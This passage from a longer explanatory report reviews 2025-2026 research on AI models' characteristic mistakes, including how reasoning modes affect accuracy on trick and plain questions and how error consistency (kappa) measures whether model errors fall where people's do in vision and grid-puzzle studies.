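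*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) measured this tendency with trick riddles and matching versions without the trick. Claude Opus 4.6 got 98.8% of the trick riddles right but only 30.1% of the plain versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96.8% and 48.3%. Both models often kept looking for a clever solution when the obvious one was correct. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97.8% and 91.1%, so a model can solve trick riddles well without assuming that every question contains a trick.

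### The same model with and without reasoning

OpenAI's o1-preview did far better than earlier models on the sibling problem, but it differed from them in both its training and how much it wrote. Comparing one model with its thinking mode on and off better isolates the effect of longer reasoning.

Tang did this with two models from early 2026, on the 100 questions that include the boat repair. Thinking raised GPT-5.4's score from 70.7% to 74.0% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 77.3% to 80.3%. These gains are ten and nine more right answers out of 300, which could be due to chance. The share of questions that GPT-5.4 got right on every run rose only from 63% to 64%.

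Most of the extra right answers came from questions about language and social situations. The table below shows the change in each model's number of right answers when thinking is turned on. It covers the five physical kinds of question with published changes, and the last row shows the kind that gained most. Each kind has five questions and, judging by the published percentages, 15 answers per model.

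| Kind of question | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Something has to be present, as at the car wash | +2 | −1 |
| The suggested device is the one that is broken | +1 | +3 |
| Conditions make a test meaningless | +3 | 0 |
| Something is not visible from a given position | −1 | +1 |
| A common misconception about physics | −4 | 0 |
| *All five physical kinds* | *+1* | *+3* |
| Hints, requests and sarcasm | +4 | +5 |

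A change of one or two answers in a single row isn't meaningful, and even a change of four could be chance. But together, the physical questions give little sign that thinking mode removes mistakes like the car wash one.

The Chinese version of the test, which translates the same questions, weakens the case further. Thinking lowered GPT-5.4's score on it from 70.7% to 65.7% and Opus 4.6's from 83.3% to 80.0%. Tang reports the English gain as a modest benefit, but it disappears in the average over both languages, where GPT-5.4 scored 69.9% with thinking and 70.7% without it, and Opus 4.6 scored about 80% either way.

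The comparison is between more reasoning and less, because a model with thinking off can still write some steps in its reply. It therefore doesn't show that reasoning is useless on such questions. Tang's questions also target known weaknesses, and thinking may help more on ordinary questions.

Results on visual tasks are also mixed. *SpatialViz-Bench* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could imagine objects turning, folding or moving. It compared a prompt that asked for written reasoning with one that asked only for the answer. Epoch AI summarises the outcome as a paradox in which written reasoning helps most closed models and harms many open ones.

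The published scores are better evidence that written reasoning lowers open models' scores than that it raises closed models' scores. Of the 14 open models tested both with and without written reasoning in the main results, 12 did worse with it, one did better and one stayed the same. Only four closed models have both scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 26.9% to 32.5% and GPT-4o from 30.8% to 31.1%, while Doubao 1.5 Vision Pro and Qwen-VL-Max each lost about four points. When the request for reasoning was worded differently, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gain shrank from 5.7 points to 1.5.

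Wang and colleagues suggest that writing an explanation interferes with a model's visual judgement. But many of the open models started out not far above the roughly 25% that guessing would score. The problems are also hard for people, since eight graduate students with strong backgrounds in spatial reasoning averaged 82% on a subset. Many of the models' errors are therefore not characteristic mistakes. The comparison left out models built to reason at length, such as o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because they could not be run without that reasoning.

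### Right answers that get lost

Small open models trained specifically to reason avoid most of that overall loss, but they gain little on simple pictures. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them. On questions about school science diagrams, full reasoning raised accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points over an immediate answer. It could help much more on mathematical problems with figures, where one model, R1-VL, went from 26% to 53%.

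The researchers also interrupted each model after every step of its reasoning and made it answer at once, which showed when the right answer first appeared and whether the model kept it to the end. On the science diagrams, the models reached the right answer but finished with a wrong one on 4–8% of questions. Across all the picture tests, they did this on 11% of multiple-choice questions and 24% of those they had to answer in their own words.

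Some of those early right answers must be luck, because a model that answers after every step gets many chances to hit the right option. If luck were the main cause, the effect should be largest in multiple choice, where a guess is more likely to succeed. The researchers found the opposite, although the two sets of questions may differ in other ways. Stopping the reasoning early saved a lot of text but didn't prevent the losses. Always stopping at the first right answer would prevent them, but that requires already knowing the answer.

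Similar losses occur in mathematics. *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) controlled how long two open models reasoned, measured in tokens, the pieces of words that models process. On 60 competition problems, the better model's accuracy rose from 28% at 500 tokens to 56% at 12,000, then fell to 55% at 16,000. That drop amounts to less than one problem, so the rise matters far more. On another set of problems, accuracy on the easiest ones peaked at roughly 1,000 to 1,500 tokens, while the hardest ones benefited from up to about 8,000. In one case, the model correctly counted 220 possibilities, then double-checked and changed its answer to 198.

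Characteristic mistakes occur on easy questions, where a model has the least to gain from extra reasoning and where continuing to reason can soon lead it to change a right answer to a wrong one. But the 2026 evidence for such losses comes mostly from small open models. For the strongest systems, the evidence consists of Tang's small differences and a few single runs, which can't show how often long reasoning causes these losses.

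### Fast modes and automatic choices

Most people use a product's default setting rather than the one that would score best on a test, and long reasoning uses the provider's time and computing power. Even Jo's four short steps made the median answer take 69% longer than with no instructions.

In May 2026, chorrocks put a version of the car wash question to consumer apps, once per setting. With thinking off, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all wrongly recommended walking. Their answers were identical word for word, which suggests a shared source within the app, so they should count as one failure. With thinking on, all but GPT-5.4 got it right.

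Several companies also offer an automatic mode, in which the system decides how long to think. On xAI's Grok 4.3, the automatic mode thought for two seconds and got the question wrong. The fast mode took four seconds and the expert mode took 23, and both got it right. Anthropic's automatic mode was right with all three models tested. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus was wrong in automatic, fast and thinking modes. One run per setting can't establish any system's error rate, but the results show that knowing which model a user has is not enough to predict whether the answer will be right.

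Letting a model choose when to think can work well if difficulty is easy to recognise. *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) presents a system that skipped thinking on up to 77.6% of a relatively easy set of mathematics problems and thought more often on harder ones. It did better than the original model, whether that model always thought or never did. But *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey of research on reasoning models, concludes that models generally match effort to difficulty badly, writing too much on simple problems and too little on complex ones. The car wash question is especially hard for such a system to judge because it is short, contains no technical terms and looks trivial.

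Suppose fast mode makes characteristic mistakes on 40% of questions with a hidden catch, and thinking mode on 5%. If an automatic system detects half of these questions and sends them to thinking mode, the overall mistake rate on them will be 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 40% = 22.5%. If it detects only one in ten, the rate will be 36.5%, hardly better than fast mode alone.

By the same arithmetic, a product's average error rate across all its answers is the sum of each mode's error rate times that mode's share of use. The figures in this example are invented.

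| Mode | Share of easy questions | Error rate | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 70% | 4% | 2.80 points |
| Automatic | 20% | 2% | 0.40 points |
| Thinking | 10% | 0.5% | 0.05 points |
| *All use* | *100%* | | *3.25%* |

The average error rate is more than six times that of the best mode. Eliminating every mistake in thinking mode would lower the average only to 3.2%, while halving the errors in fast mode would lower it to 1.85%.

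The mix of modes matters more when their error rates are further apart. On Tang's English questions, GPT-5.4 was wrong 29.3% of the time with thinking off and 26.0% with it on, so any mix of the two would fall within that 3.3-point range. On the single question tested in the consumer apps, the setting determined whether the answer was right for most of the GPT models. To find out which case is more typical, someone would have to run a large set of easy questions several times at every setting of each product, then weight the results by how much people use each setting, using figures that the companies have.

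A small model can come close to a large one on average and still be less reliable. In Tang's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only three points below Opus 4.6 with thinking off (74.3% against 77.3%). But Haiku got just 58% of the questions right on every run, compared with 71% for Opus, so more of its mistakes appeared in some runs but not others.

Fast answers can also improve without a reasoning mode. With the same ten-line prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose to drive in 17 of 20 runs, and Sonnet 4.6, with thinking off, did so in 100 of 100. The difference is too large to be explained by chance, but both tests used a single question, which was already famous by the time of the second.

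## Measuring whether mistakes fall where people's do

Accuracy scores can't show whether a model's mistakes resemble human ones. A model and a person who each get 80 of 100 questions right may have missed the same 20 questions or 20 different ones. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know how individual people answered each question, and most AI tests don't include that data.

### Three senses of "human-like"

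A model's mistakes can resemble people's by falling on the same items. To check this, researchers need only a record of which items the model and each person got right.

A model can also give the same wrong answer as people. If a person calls the silhouette of a bear a dog and a model calls it an oven, they have failed on the same item but made different mistakes. Measuring this requires data on which answers were given, not just whether they were right, from enough people to show which wrong answer is most common. When a question has only two options, as the car wash question does, failing on the same item means giving the same wrong answer.

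Finally, a model can fail for the same reason as a person. Researchers can test for this by changing one feature of an item and seeing whether the change misleads both people and the model, or by comparing activity inside the model with activity in a brain. Matching errors alone can't establish a shared reason, because different processes can produce the same result, just as two programs can sort a list by different steps.

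Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, compared 43 image-recognition models with two macaques. They used recordings of 100 neurons in each monkey's visual cortex, made while it viewed 3,200 pictures of things such as boats, chairs and faces. For each pair of categories, they calculated from the neural activity how strongly each monkey's brain leaned towards one or the other on every picture, and they did the same with the models' internal activity. The correlation between these leanings was 0.57 for the two monkeys and averaged 0.29 between models and monkeys. Models that were more accurate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, tended to resemble the monkeys less.

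Two monkeys are a small sample, and these models only classify images, so the result may not apply to today's general-purpose systems. The method would still be useful when errors are rare, because it compares leanings on every picture, including those both solvers get right. But it requires access to a model's internal activity, which outsiders seldom have for the leading commercial models.

### How error consistency works

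Most of this research uses a statistic called error consistency, written κ (kappa), to measure whether people and models fail on the same items. Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann introduced it for comparing people with neural networks in *Beyond accuracy* (2020), a vision study unrelated to the medical-exam evaluation with the same main title. They adapted Cohen's kappa, which social scientists use to measure agreement between raters.

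The calculation starts with the observed agreement, which is the share of items on which both solvers are right or both are wrong. Two accurate solvers will agree on most items even if their errors are unrelated. If each gets 95% right, they will agree about 90.5% of the time by chance. For solvers with accuracies p and q, the agreement expected by chance is the probability that both are right plus the probability that both are wrong:

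expected agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

κ is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that it could be:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of 1 means that the two solvers fail on exactly the same items, and a κ of 0 means that their errors overlap no more than chance would produce. A negative κ means that they tend to fail on different items. For two equally accurate solvers, a κ of 0.4 is what would result if one copied the other on 40% of items and answered independently on the rest (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*).

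Now suppose a person gets 80% of 1,000 items right and a model gets 98% right. Expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.788. To make the model's errors as human-like as possible, let all 20 fall among the 200 items the person missed. Both are then right on 800 items and wrong on 20, so observed agreement is 0.82. That gives κ = (0.82 − 0.788) ÷ (1 − 0.788), or about 0.15.

The score is low because the person missed another 180 items that the model got right, and κ counts each of these as a disagreement. The table shows how the score changes as the model improves while the person stays at 80%.

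| Model's accuracy | Expected agreement | κ if the person missed every item the model missed | κ if the person missed 60% of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.680 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.740 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 95% | 0.770 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 98% | 0.788 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 99% | 0.794 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 99.9% | 0.799 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Rearranging the formula shows why this happens. Let h be the person's error rate, m the model's error rate, and s the share of the model's errors that fall on items the person also missed. Then:

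κ = 2m(s − h) ÷ (h + m − 2hm)

The part in the first brackets, s − h, measures whether the model's errors fall on the person's missed items more often than by chance. But the formula multiplies it by the model's error rate, so κ approaches zero as the model approaches perfection, no matter how human-like its remaining errors are. Klein and colleagues prove that κ is always zero when exactly one of two solvers is perfect.

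### Measuring likeness when mistakes are rare

A forecast that mistakes will become both rare and human-like is almost bound to fail if κ is the measure. For example, a κ above 0.4 is impossible when a model is 98% accurate and the people it is compared with are 80% accurate. A falling κ could also make errors seem to be getting stranger when they aren't. Throughout the last column of the table, the person misses 60% of the items that the model misses, yet κ falls from 0.50 to almost zero.

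A better measure for this forecast compares the share of the model's missed items that people also miss (s) with the share of all items that people miss (h). In the worked example, the person misses 100% of the items the model misses and 20% of items overall, so the model's errors are clearly concentrated where the person's are. This comparison means the same thing whether the model is 80% or 99.9% accurate.

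Its main drawback is that good models make few errors to examine. A model that is 98% accurate makes about 20 errors on 1,000 items. If people also miss 12 of those 20, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. With 200 errors the range would shrink to about 53–67%, but getting them would take 10,000 items. People would need to answer only the 200 that the model failed and a random sample of the full set, mixed together so that nobody knows which are which.

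Faulty answer keys could distort the result. If the official answer to a question is wrong, a good model and a careful person will both give the right answer and be marked wrong, which counts as a shared mistake. As a model's real errors become rarer, these false ones make up a larger share of its recorded errors. Its mistakes would then appear to become more human-like, even though only that share had changed. Someone therefore has to recheck the key for every question the model fails.

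The test also has to include items that many people find hard, since attentive adults hardly ever fail the easy ones. A model's characteristic mistakes are by definition unlike human ones, so the forecast depends on what share of its remaining errors they make up.

### The human ceiling and its uncertainty

People don't all fail on the same items either, so researchers judge a model's score against the average κ between pairs of people, which they call the human ceiling. If two people typically reach only 0.4 or 0.5 with each other, it would be unfair to expect a model to reach 1.

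A model can score above the human ceiling, despite the name. Suppose two people each miss 20 of 100 items, ten of them the same. Their κ with each other is 0.38. A model that misses only the ten shared items has a κ of 0.62 with each person, because it makes none of the errors that only one of them makes. A model above the ceiling may therefore be closer to what people have in common than one person usually is to another, but that doesn't make it "more human" than people.

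κ is also imprecise on small samples, since a few items can change it a lot. Klein and colleagues found that, even with 400 trials, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in earlier work. They recommend at least 1,000 trials per solver and items on which accuracy is around 75% and never above 90%.

That advice creates a problem for a ten-year forecast. To keep strong models near 75%, testers have to make the questions harder as the models improve, so the test becomes less like the easy questions on which characteristic mistakes occur.

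### Pictures from 2020 to 2025

Researchers have made such comparisons on reasoning tasks too, but the longest record is for image recognition. *Beyond accuracy* tested 16 convolutional neural networks, then the standard type of image-recognition model, on altered pictures that people had seen for a fifth of a second each. On line drawings, and on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, κ between people and networks was close to zero. The networks agreed with each other even more than people agreed with each other.

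Unequal accuracy accounted for some of that difference. On a third set of images, which were black silhouettes, people averaged 75% correct and the networks 54%. A person and a network with those accuracies cannot have a κ above 0.56, while two people who each get 75% right could in principle reach 1.

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to 52 models and 90 people, who completed 85,120 trials across 17 sets of distorted pictures. The best models now matched or exceeded human accuracy on most sets. People and models still made different errors, but κ often rose when developers trained models on ten to 1,000 times as many images.

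Klein and colleagues reanalysed those results and confirmed that people agreed with each other more than models agreed with people. But each model's confidence interval overlapped with that of the model ranked next to it, so the evidence for a gap between people and models was much stronger than the evidence for a ranking of models.

By 2025, models trained on billions of web images had probably seen many of the standard distortions, such as blur. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, therefore invented six distortions that rarely occur online. One rebuilds a picture from small tiles of other pictures, and another covers most of it with unrelated patches. Nineteen people who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds averaged 47.0%. The best person scored 55.2%, and the best of 58 models scored 67.5%.

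Li and colleagues give κ between people and models as 0.15 to 0.45 in one place and 0 to 0.4 in another. They take this as a sign that models recognise objects by strategies people don't use. For example, under the heaviest patching, which hides about 92% of the object, some models apparently identify it from the background.

The range is hard to interpret without a human ceiling, which Li and colleagues couldn't calculate because each person saw different pictures. They also compared each model with a single list of human answers covering every strength of distortion. Mixing easy and hard pictures can raise κ by itself. Suppose a person and a model both get 95% of the easy half and 25% of the hard half right, and their errors within each half are unrelated. Their κ over the whole set is 0.51, only because both do worse on the hard half. Geirhos and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating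 κ separately for each strength of distortion and then averaging.

So some of the agreement on *LAION-C* may only show that heavily distorted pictures are hard for everybody. Differences in accuracy, by contrast, limit how high κ can go, but not enough to explain the low values. Two solvers with accuracies of 67.5% and 47% could still reach a κ of about 0.60.

### Accuracy and likeness in newer models

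*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models, including the most recent systems, on four tasks about grouping. Gestalt psychologists, who studied how people see parts as wholes, first described the principles behind these tasks. Fifteen of the models are encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers, and the other 30 are vision-language models, which answer in words.

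In one task, the model names the object in a black silhouette, choosing from 16 categories. In two others, it picks the odd one out of three colours or three everyday objects. In the fourth, it counts the groups of coloured points in a chart. Only the silhouettes allow a comparison of accuracy with κ, because they have both correct answers and a record of how ten individual people responded. The records come from the silhouette experiment used in *Beyond accuracy*, in which people had a fifth of a second to look, so they are easier to beat than people with unlimited time.

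Thirty-four of the 45 models got more silhouettes right than the average person, who scored 71.9%. Only four of those 34 reached the human ceiling of κ = 0.489: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The median κ of the other 30 was 78% of the ceiling.

The table shows the results for several successive models from three companies. The last column gives the share of silhouettes for which the model chose the ten people's most common answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

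| Model | Accuracy | κ with people | Same as the most common human answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.5% | 0.470 | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.2% | 0.460 | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.536 | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 | 80.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.5% | 0.431 | 80.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 | 81.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 0.329 | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.7% | 0.389 | 71.3% |
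| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 0.372 | 76.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.1% | 0.478 | 83.3% |
| *Ten people* | *71.9%* | *0.489* | |

The results in *More Accurate, Less Human* suggest that accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model errs where people do. Across all 45 models, accuracy was weakly positively correlated with human-likeness (a rank correlation of 0.38), although the title implies that likeness falls as accuracy rises. When Athreya and Malladi compared models in pairs, the more accurate one had the lower κ in only 37% of cases. They acknowledge that some of the leading models combine high accuracy with human-like errors.

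The title better fits the results for the 21 of 23 closed commercial models that were more accurate than people. Among these, the nine that scored below 80% had an average κ of 0.47, and the 12 that scored above 80% averaged 0.41. Some decline is expected, because a model further ahead of people correctly answers more of the items they missed. The difference is also small for a test with so few pictures.

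The silhouette test used only 80 trials. When comparing a model with one person, if the interval is about 0.2 wide with 400 trials, it would be about 0.45 wide with 80. Averaging over ten people reduces that uncertainty but doesn't remove it. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest κ, still includes the human ceiling. Gemini 3 Flash missed the ceiling by only 0.007, so five models could easily have reached it instead of four.

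κ doesn't show a consistent trend over time either. It was higher in the later OpenAI and Google models in the table than in the earlier ones. Among Anthropic's models, it rose sharply with Claude Opus 4.6 and then fell below its starting level.

The last column helps to explain the fall. Claude Opus 4.6 got 62 silhouettes right and gave the most common human answer on 65, so there must be at least three where that answer was wrong and the model repeated it. Claude Opus 4.7 got 65 right but gave the most common human answer on only 55, so better recognition here made it less like people: it must have been right on at least ten silhouettes where the most common human answer was wrong.

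Likeness to people also doesn't carry over well from one task to another. When choosing the odd one out of three objects, Claude Opus 4.6 made the usual human choice 40.4% of the time. Always naming the first object would have matched that choice 39% of the time. GPT-5.5 did best, at 56.2%. A high κ on silhouettes therefore doesn't show that a model makes human-like mistakes in general.

### Making errors more human-like by blurring the picture

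Researchers can raise κ without retraining a model. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred pictures with a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail and keeps the broad shapes, before showing them to a model. They used the 17 sets of pictures from Geirhos and colleagues and compared the model's answers with those of people who had seen the unblurred versions.

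| | κ with people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, original pictures | 0.28 | 78% |
| The same model, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 72% |
| People | 0.43 | 72% |

Blurring closed more than half of the gap in κ between the model and people, but lowered accuracy by six percentage points. Wolff and colleagues attribute the gain to the limits of what people can take in from a brief look. The eye's optics and early visual processing remove much of the fine detail, so a blurred picture gives the model information closer to what a person had. Lower accuracy alone does not explain the gain, because filters that kept only the fine detail made the model much less accurate and κ remained low.

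The result also shows how easily people can misjudge the reason for a model's errors when κ is high. The previous record, 0.31, belonged to Imagen, a model built to generate pictures, and other researchers had suggested that learning to do this might make its errors more human-like. But Imagen also shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels first, which removes fine detail. When Wolff and colleagues shrank the pictures the same way for OpenCLIP, which doesn't generate pictures, its κ rose to 0.35.

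They then calculated the best combinations of κ and accuracy that any model could achieve on these pictures. The highest possible average κ is 0.674, well above the human ceiling of 0.43, but a model would have to be only 67% accurate to reach it. As accuracy rises from there towards 100%, the highest possible κ falls towards zero. A model that starts well below that limit, as OpenCLIP does, can still become both more accurate and more human-like.

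Limiting what a model sees makes sense for studying human vision, but a developer selling a product has little reason to accept the six-point drop in accuracy, unless more predictable errors are worth the extra mistakes.

Giving people longer to look would make the comparison more like ordinary use, but Wolff and colleagues warn that people would then make fewer errors. A larger share of those errors would be random, caused by lapses of attention or slips of the hand. Two people's errors would therefore be less likely to fall on the same pictures, and the human ceiling would probably drop. The same is probably true of easy text questions, which attentive adults seldom get wrong.

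## Comparing the reasoning errors of people and models

Two studies from 2026 used individual people's answers to compare the reasoning errors of people and models on questions that people often get wrong. One covers everyday cause and effect, and the other puzzles made of coloured grids. Their main results seem to conflict.

### Everyday cause and effect

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, wrote 433 short scenes about a character named Ali, each with a blank and two possible ways to fill it. In one, a painting is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the reader must say whether the painting is now north or south of Ali. It is still north, because turning around doesn't move anything. The scenes cover 11 kinds of situation. Some ask for the outcome of an event and others for its cause, which makes 22 groups of about 20 scenes.

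In January 2025, 142 online participants judged 55 scenes each, and each scene got about 18 answers. They averaged 71% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They did best when an action changed an object, as when Ali pours water into a cup (92%), and worse when the action left the object as it was (79%). With compass directions, they were right 64% of the time about distant things such as cities and 58% of the time about nearby things such as paintings.

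The researchers gave the same scenes to 46 models. Gemma 4 12B, a mid-sized open model from Google, scored only 61%, but it had trouble with much the same groups of scenes as people did. Across the 22 groups, people's accuracy had a correlation of 0.89 with how strongly the model favoured the right answer, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. In 15 of the groups, the average of the other participants did not predict one person's answers clearly better than the model did.

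DeepSeek-R1 (90%) and GPT-5.2 (87%) did better than people, but their results followed the human pattern less closely. This is partly because a model that misses only one scene in ten makes few errors that could match people's, which is also a problem when measuring error consistency. DeepSeek-R1 still showed some of the human pattern in its chains of thought, which were longer for scenes that people found harder, even among scenes of the same kind.

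To find out why Gemma's errors resembled people's, Studdiford and Lupyan examined its attention heads, the components that combine information from different words in a text. They changed each scene in two ways, by swapping an irrelevant detail (the painting for a mountain) and by swapping the relation that should determine the answer (north for south). Some heads affected the model's answer mainly when the detail changed, and others mainly when the relation changed. When the researchers switched off the heads that responded to irrelevant details, the model's match with people quickly got worse. Switching off the heads that responded to the relation harmed the match less than switching off heads at random.

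Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that the model resembles people because both react to the whole content of a scene, including details that shouldn't matter. The experiment supports this for the model, but switching off the detail-sensitive heads also lowered its accuracy, so general damage may explain some of the lost resemblance to people. For people, the conclusion is an inference from their answers, since nobody can switch off parts of a participant's brain in the same way.

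### The soup on the table

The shared errors matter less if they aren't really errors. In one scene, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader must say whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The correct answer in the key is "colder", because the soup isn't on the stove, but people and models mostly chose "warmer". When people were told that the soup got colder and asked where it was, they usually chose the table, so they evidently knew that soup cools there.

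The researchers then changed the food. With coffee on the table, 79% of people chose "colder", compared with fewer than 1% when it was stew. Studdiford and Lupyan treat the food as irrelevant, so they conclude that people's reasoning depends on content that would not matter under a general rule.

A reader could reasonably object that the food is relevant. Coffee is usually hot when it reaches the table, and few people would heat a cup of it on a stove. People do heat stew on a stove, so a writer who mentions Ali turning one on probably means that Ali is about to heat the stew. The scene also leaves out the stew's temperature, and stew straight from the fridge would get warmer on the table anyway. Studdiford and Lupyan concede that the problems have "some inherent ambiguity", which is why they asked for the more likely answer instead of the certain one.

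The stew is an awkward case for the 95% rule because nearly everyone gives the same answer, and the key marks it as wrong. If people read the story as implying that Ali heats the stew, the key should change, but if they overlooked the word "table", nearly everyone has made the same mistake. A follow-up question could distinguish these explanations by asking where the stew was when it got warmer. Someone who says "on the stove" has added a step to the story, while someone who says that the stove warmed it from across the room has made an error.

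The researchers did rule out guessing as the main explanation. Later in the session, they retested a second group (70 people according to one part of the paper, 49 according to another) on the questions they had got wrong. People who had missed a question were 3.8 times as likely to miss it again. But people would also repeat an answer that came from a different reading of the question, so this result can't show that the answers were errors.

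Some scenes are less ambiguous. Knocking over an empty teapot can't make a table wet, yet people were twice as likely to think that it did as they were with an empty jar. The painting that stays north of Ali is also a clear case. People and models therefore do share some real errors, but the size of the overlap, and of the gap between people and the most accurate models, is uncertain until somebody re-marks the ambiguous scenes. On a scene like the stew, a model can gain a point with an answer that almost no person would give, and that answer isn't obviously the better one.

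### Wrong rules on grid puzzles

Grid puzzles have more clearly defined right answers. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the solver usually sees two to five pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, filling in every cell of the result. Because there are no options to choose from, a wrong answer can reveal a lot about the rule the solver used.

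In one puzzle, every shape turns blue except the least common one, which turns red. The red shape happens to be the rightmost in the first two examples, but not in the third. The most common wrong answer is to colour the rightmost shape red.

In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) wanted to recover such wrong rules for thousands of answers. They started with a large record of people's attempts at 800 ARC puzzles and removed blank grids, copies of a grid already on the screen, and near misses that looked like slips of the mouse. That left 7,402 wrong attempts by 1,387 people.

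For each puzzle, the researchers had a short computer program that carried out the correct rule. They showed a language model this program and one wrong answer, and it proposed changes to at most eight lines that might turn the correct rule into the mistaken one. They then ran each altered program and counted it as an explanation only if it produced that same wrong answer.

The method found at least one program for 49% of the wrong attempts. The researchers also sorted the programs for half of the puzzles by type of error.

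| Kind of error | Example | Share of explained human errors |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing by the wrong feature | Colouring the rightmost shape instead of the rarest | 45% |
| Leaving out part of the rule | Copying a pattern four times without rotating the copies | 12% |
| Using the wrong transformation | Reflecting the copies instead of rotating them | 11% |
| Four rarer kinds | Being off by one cell, or doing the steps in the wrong order | Under 5% each |
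| No recognisable kind | A rule unrelated to the correct one | 22% |

A language model sorted the errors, so the shares are approximate. When LeGris and colleagues tested the whole procedure on 148 artificial errors of known kinds, it classified at most 76% of them correctly.

People's wrong rules were also simpler than the correct ones. On puzzles for which people had written the correct programs, the wrong programs were 19% shorter than the correct ones. Editing alone tends to shorten programs, but only by 5% when the researchers used it to reproduce correct answers. About a fifth of the explained errors came from rules that fitted some of the examples but not all, and these rules fitted the earliest examples more often than the latest. LeGris and colleagues suggest that people settle for a rule that seems good enough, although the puzzle designers may also have put simpler examples first.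 Another 1.7% of the errors came from rules that fitted every example, so a few "wrong" answers are arguably as good as the official ones.

### The same test for models

LeGris and colleagues then gave 400 of the puzzles to two open models, GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, ten times each. They ran GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high reasoning effort, which shows how effort affects the same model. People solve about 60% of these puzzles on their first attempt.

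The last column of the table shows how well classifiers could tell the models' errors from human ones. The researchers trained the classifiers on the changes to each program, such as how many rotations or recolourings it had gained or lost. The score, called AUC, is the probability that a classifier shown one human error and one model error on the same puzzle picks out the model's. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect classifier 1. The ranges cover three types of classifier.

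| | Accuracy | How much shorter the wrong rules are | Errors from choosing by the wrong feature | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25% | 29% | 43% | 0.68–0.77 (low and medium) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51% | 23% | 49% | 0.68–0.77 (low and medium) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72% | 19% | 62% | 0.57–0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 12% | 64% | 0.58–0.61 |

More reasoning effort made GPT-OSS-120B more accurate, and the wrong rules it still produced left out less. Its errors also became harder to tell from people's. For the two settings that did better than people, the classifiers were not reliably better than chance at telling the errors apart.

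That result is striking if you expect strong models to make alien errors, but it has three weaknesses. First, the method found programs for only 54% of GPT-OSS-120B's errors at high effort and 52% of Qwen's. It excluded answers too strange to reach with a few edits, so the comparison covers only errors fairly close to the correct rule. Second, the stronger settings made fewer errors to compare. On the 56 puzzles used for the scores, which people and all four settings failed at least once, GPT-OSS-120B made 128 errors that the method could explain at high effort and 206 at low effort. Third, the classifiers used only counts of operations, so they could miss differences that a person would notice.

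People and models still differ on other measures. Extra arithmetic, such as doubling a number, appeared in about 5% of human errors and 10–16% of model errors, depending on the model setting. People more often skipped a single drawing or colouring step. Choosing by the wrong feature accounted for 45% of human errors, and models were closer to that share at low effort (43%) than at high effort (62%), though the human figure comes from a larger set of puzzles.

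GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-27B are also not the strongest models. LeGris and colleagues note that the most capable models now solve nearly all of these puzzles, which leaves too few errors to study this way. Researchers would need harder puzzles to repeat the comparison with those models.

### Similar errors on different puzzles

People and models mostly made errors on different puzzles, even when the errors looked alike. LeGris and colleagues ranked the 400 puzzles by how often people solved them and again by how often each model setting did. The human ranking had a correlation of 0.30 to 0.34 with each model ranking, while the model rankings had correlations of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another.

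The second range overstates how much different models agree, because three of the six pairs compare GPT-OSS-120B with itself at another level of effort. The first range probably understates how much people and models agree, because success rates based on ten attempts are noisy, and random noise lowers a correlation. The paper also doesn't report how well the rankings of two groups of people would agree, so readers can't compare 0.30 with the level of agreement between people.

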